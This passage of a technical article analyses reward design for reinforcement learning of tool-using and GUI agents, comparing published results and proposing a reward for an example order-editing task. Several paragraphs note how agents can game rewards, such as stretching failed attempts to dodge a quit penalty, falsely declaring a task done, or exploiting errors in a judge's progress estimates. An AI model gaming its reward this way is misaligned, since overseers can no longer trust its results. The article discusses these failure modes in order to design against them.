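Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, compared several of these choices directly. Their agents plan trips by calling tools such as a flight search, so the results may not carry over to GUIs. Each itinerary has to satisfy commonsense rules, such as not inventing hotels, and the user's own constraints, such as a budget. A program calculates the share of checks passed in each category and whether the plan passed them all. The team built four rewards from these scores:

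- SUM adds up all the scores, including the shares of checks passed.
- MACRO gives a point for passing every commonsense check, another for meeting every user constraint, and a third for doing both.
- SUCCESS is 1 if the plan passes everything and 0 otherwise.
- CURRICULUM starts as SUM and changes to SUCCESS during training.

Wu and colleagues call SUM dense, but all four rewards come at the end of the attempt. The experiment therefore compares amounts of partial credit and doesn't test rewards for individual steps.

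They used GRPO with groups of eight to train models of three sizes on the same 1,000 tasks. The table shows success rates on 1,000 test tasks, then average accuracy on seven sets of factual questions that the agents answered with a Wikipedia search tool. Both are percentages.

| Reward | Travel, 1.5B | Travel, 3B | Travel, 7B | Questions, 1.5B | Questions, 3B | Questions, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
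| None (supervised training only) | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 | 11.5 | 30.7 | 41.9 |
| SUM | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 | 24.3 | 31.6 | 36.7 |
| MACRO | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 | 25.6 | 34.2 | 42.9 |
| SUCCESS | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 | 21.8 | 31.6 | 38.7 |
| CURRICULUM | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 | 16.9 | 35.0 | 41.1 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that small models need the staged reward, that the 7B model does best with the dense reward, and that outcome-only rewards are insufficient. The last claim is too strong, because the outcome-only reward, SUCCESS, tripled the 7B model's success rate and, though it never came first, was always within 3.3 points of the best reward. With 1,000 test tasks, a gap of 2 points could easily be chance.

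The starting models' success rates help explain why the sparse reward did so well. If all tasks were equally hard, a model that succeeds 6.9% of the time would produce both successes and failures in 44% of its groups of eight attempts, and a model that succeeds 19.7% of the time would do so in 83%. The experiment provides little evidence about agents that almost never succeed.

The paper also attributes the drop in the largest model's accuracy on factual questions, from 41.9% to 36.7% for the 7B model under SUM, to overly dense rewards. But density alone doesn't explain the pattern, because SUCCESS, the sparsest reward, also lowered the 7B model's accuracy, while MACRO, which lies between them in density, raised it slightly. The 3B model's accuracy didn't fall under any of the four rewards.

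The choice of training tasks mattered more than the choice of reward. With the CURRICULUM reward, the 3B model reached 49.9% after training on a mixture of easy, medium and hard tasks, but only 25.9% after training on hard tasks alone. Partial credit early in training didn't make up for a lack of tasks the model could finish.

### MobileGUI-RL's reward, term by term

*MobileGUI-RL* uses one formula for successful attempts and another for failures:

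Success: R = r_base · clip(e^(−κT), α_min, α_max)

Failure: R = −β(1 − T/T_max)

Here T is the number of steps, T_max is the step limit, and r_base is the reward for success. κ (λ in the paper) sets how fast the reward falls with length, and β is the largest penalty for giving up. A 72-billion-parameter model judges success from the last few screenshots.

The exponential rewards quick completion, and the clip function keeps the exponential's value between α_min and α_max. The lower limit matters more, because it gives even a very slow success a positive reward. Failures never earn more than zero, so every success scores higher than every failure.

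The failure formula is the early-exit penalty, which runs from nearly −β for quitting at once to zero for using every step. An example could use κ = 0.02, limits of 0.5 and 1, β = 0.5 and a maximum of 25 steps. All of these values except the 25-step maximum are illustrative.

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with a pass/fail reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in 12 steps | 0.79 | +1.07 | +1 |
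| Succeeds in 20 steps | 0.67 | +0.83 | +1 |
| Fails after 25 steps | 0 | −0.54 | −1 |
| Gives up after 5 steps | −0.40 | −1.36 | −1 |

Neither term measures progress. An agent that types the right address and stops after 10 steps gets −0.30, while one that spends 25 steps in the wrong part of the site gets 0.

The penalty also fits awkwardly with another part of the method, which discards groups in which every attempt fails. The stated reason is that such groups have zero rewards and produce no update. But with the penalty, failures of different lengths get different rewards, so these groups can produce an update. If the filter removes every group without a success, the penalty affects training only in groups that contain both successes and failures. If it removes only groups whose rewards are all equal, the agent learns from the remaining groups of failures to keep going for as long as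 possible.

The ablation on AndroidWorld replaced the whole formula with 1 for success and 0 for failure:

| Training | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.0% | 31.5% |
| Full method | 30.0% | 44.8% |
| Pass/fail reward | 23.5% | 35.5% |
| No easy-to-hard ordering of tasks | 25.0% | 34.0% |
| No filtering of unsuitable tasks | 28.5% | 41.0% |

The pass/fail reward produced only 1.5 points of the smaller model's 8-point gain and 4 points of the larger model's 13-point gain. The paper attributes the difference to the decaying reward, but the comparison also removed the early-exit penalty, so either term could be responsible. For the 32B model, task order mattered slightly more than the reward.

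### What do larger training runs use?

Hu and colleagues describe a trend toward composite rewards with several tiers, but five reports on larger training efforts show less of it. The 2025 reports are *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report*, on ByteDance's GUI agent, and *ComputerRL*, on a desktop agent that can also call software directly. The 2026 reports are *CUA-Gym*, *SCALECUA*, and *Qwen-CUA* by Shuai Bai, Tianyi Bai and colleagues at Alibaba.

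| Report | Model size (parameters) | Terminal reward | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* | 230 billion | Program, judge or outcome reward model, depending on the task | Format rewards and length penalties in some settings |
| *ComputerRL* | 9 billion | Checker, pass/fail | Format of each action |
| *CUA-Gym* | 35 and 397 billion | Checker, score from 0 to 1 | None |
| *SCALECUA* | 8 to 9 billion | Checker, usually pass/fail, with partial credit for some tasks | −0.2 for running out of steps |
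| *Qwen-CUA* | 397 billion | Checker, score from 0 to 1 | None |

None of the five designs rewards individual steps for progress, and any partial credit is for the final state. ComputerRL assigns a reward to each action, but the reward is 1 for every correctly formatted action in a successful attempt and 0 for everything else, so it doesn't indicate which steps made progress.

ComputerRL changes the size of the updates because it normalizes rewards over all the steps in a group of attempts. Suppose one attempt succeeds in 12 steps and three fail after 50 steps each. Only 12 of the 162 steps earn a reward, so each of those 12 gets an advantage of +3.54, compared with +1.73 if GRPO counted each attempt once.

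SCALECUA subtracts 0.2 when an agent uses all 50 turns without finishing, while MobileGUI-RL penalizes agents that quit early. Among failed attempts, SCALECUA's penalty favors wrongly declaring the task done over continuing to the limit. The appropriate penalty depends on whether the agent tends to give up early or to keep acting without making progress.

CUA-Gym's reward has no term for efficiency, yet its agent's attempts became 33% to 45% shorter at the same level of performance. CUA-Gym attributes this to the step limit, since attempts that run out of steps fail. But the agent also learned to issue 1.4 to 1.9 actions per turn instead of about one, which is enough to account for the whole reduction. It seems to have used fewer turns without taking fewer actions.

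### Easier tasks in place of dense rewards

These teams deal with sparse rewards mainly by choosing tasks selectively. Qwen-CUA tries each candidate task eight times and keeps it only if some attempts succeed and others fail. SCALECUA concentrates on tasks that the agent currently completes about half the time. Without that sampling method, its OSWorld score fell from 68.7% to 63.7%.

SCALECUA also finds the step where a failed attempt went wrong and splits the task into smaller ones, each with its own starting state and checker. For order 1042, one smaller task could start with the new address already in the form, so that the agent only has to save it. Qwen-CUA similarly divides long workflows into phases and can store the state at the end of one as the starting point for the next. This gives the agent feedback partway through a long job without adding a reward for progress. Each small task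 has its own terminal reward, which the agent gets only if it finishes that task.

*UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* relies more on its training algorithm. It uses PPO and trains the critic before the agent starts learning, so that the critic can help assign credit over long attempts.

A terminal reward still has to be accurate, and SCALECUA's may not be. Experts reviewed 100 attempts at its generated OSWorld tasks and judged 82 successful and 18 unsuccessful. The checkers rejected 13 of the successes and accepted 9 of the failures. At those rates, the average terminal reward for a success is only 0.34 higher than for a failure, though 18 failures are too few for a precise estimate. Adjusting λ wouldn't correct the checkers' errors.

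None of the five reports includes a comparison with the same agent trained on a progress reward, so their success doesn't show that such a reward would have been useless. Reinforcement learning may also account for a small part of the final result. In Qwen-CUA's last round, it raised the score on held-out tasks from 0.734 to 0.770. He et al. took the opposite approach with PRO-CUA, training much smaller agents on step scores alone. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) is closer to the larger systems. It uses a single yes-or-no judgment of completion as the reward, as a hint to the agent, and as a check before the agent stops.

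### A full reward for order 1042

A designer who runs a copy of the shop and trains with GRPO could combine the parts like this:

```
after each attempt:
    if checker(before, after) = 1:
        return 1
    if anything changed except the staff log and login records:
        return 0
    return 0.1 × progress(final page)

progress(final page) =
    0.75 if order 1042's edit form contains the new address
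    0.5  if order 1042's edit form is open
    0.25 if order 1042's page is open
    0    otherwise

advantage = reward − the group's mean reward
```

The checker is the one used earlier for order 1042, which compares the whole database before and after the attempt. Every successful attempt earns exactly 1, whatever route the agent took.

A failed attempt that changed the shop's data gets a reward of 0, with no credit for progress, because a wrong address on order 1041 is worse than no change at all. It isn't penalized further, because a penalty would affect only agents that try to save something and would make the timid policy more attractive.

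A program measures progress by reading the page directly at the end of the attempt, so an agent that types the address and then clicks Cancel loses the credit for typing it. The agent also can't earn credit by claiming to have made progress.

With λ = 0.1, an agent that stops just before saving earns 0.075. Trying to save is therefore better for any agent that succeeds more than 7.5% of the time, even if its failures end with no progress. For a weaker agent, the designer could add the easier task that starts with the form filled in.

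The advantage is not divided by the standard deviation, so λ still affects it when every attempt fails. The table shows six attempts, first as one group and then without the two successes.

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage among all six | Advantage among the four failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves the address by the usual route | 1 | +0.65 | |
| Opens the order by its URL and saves the address | 1 | +0.65 | |
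| Types the address and stops | 0.075 | −0.275 | +0.05 |
| Types the address, cancels and stops | 0.025 | −0.325 | 0 |
| Saves the address to order 1041 | 0 | −0.35 | −0.025 |
| Never finds the order | 0 | −0.35 | −0.025 |

The four failures still get a ranking, but their advantages are small enough that a success elsewhere in the batch outweighs them.

Once the agent completes the task 25% of the time, the designer can set λ to zero. At that rate, about 90% of groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures, so the progress term adds little.

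The reward has no bonus for speed and no penalty for quitting. A 30-step limit leaves room for a few mistakes on a 12-step task but keeps the agent from wandering indefinitely, and the progress term gives it some reason not to quit at the start. If the trained agent is slow, the designer could add a speed bonus for successful runs only.

Before training, the designer should run the reward on the starting state and a correct final state, as UI-Mate does with its checkers. CUA-Gym does the same and also rejects code that awards points merely because a file exists. For order 1042, the designer should also test one state for each level of progress, plus one with the right address saved to the wrong order.

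If someone else runs the shop, a model would have to judge success and estimate progress from the screen. Its progress estimates would contain more errors that the agent could exploit, so λ should be smaller or zero.
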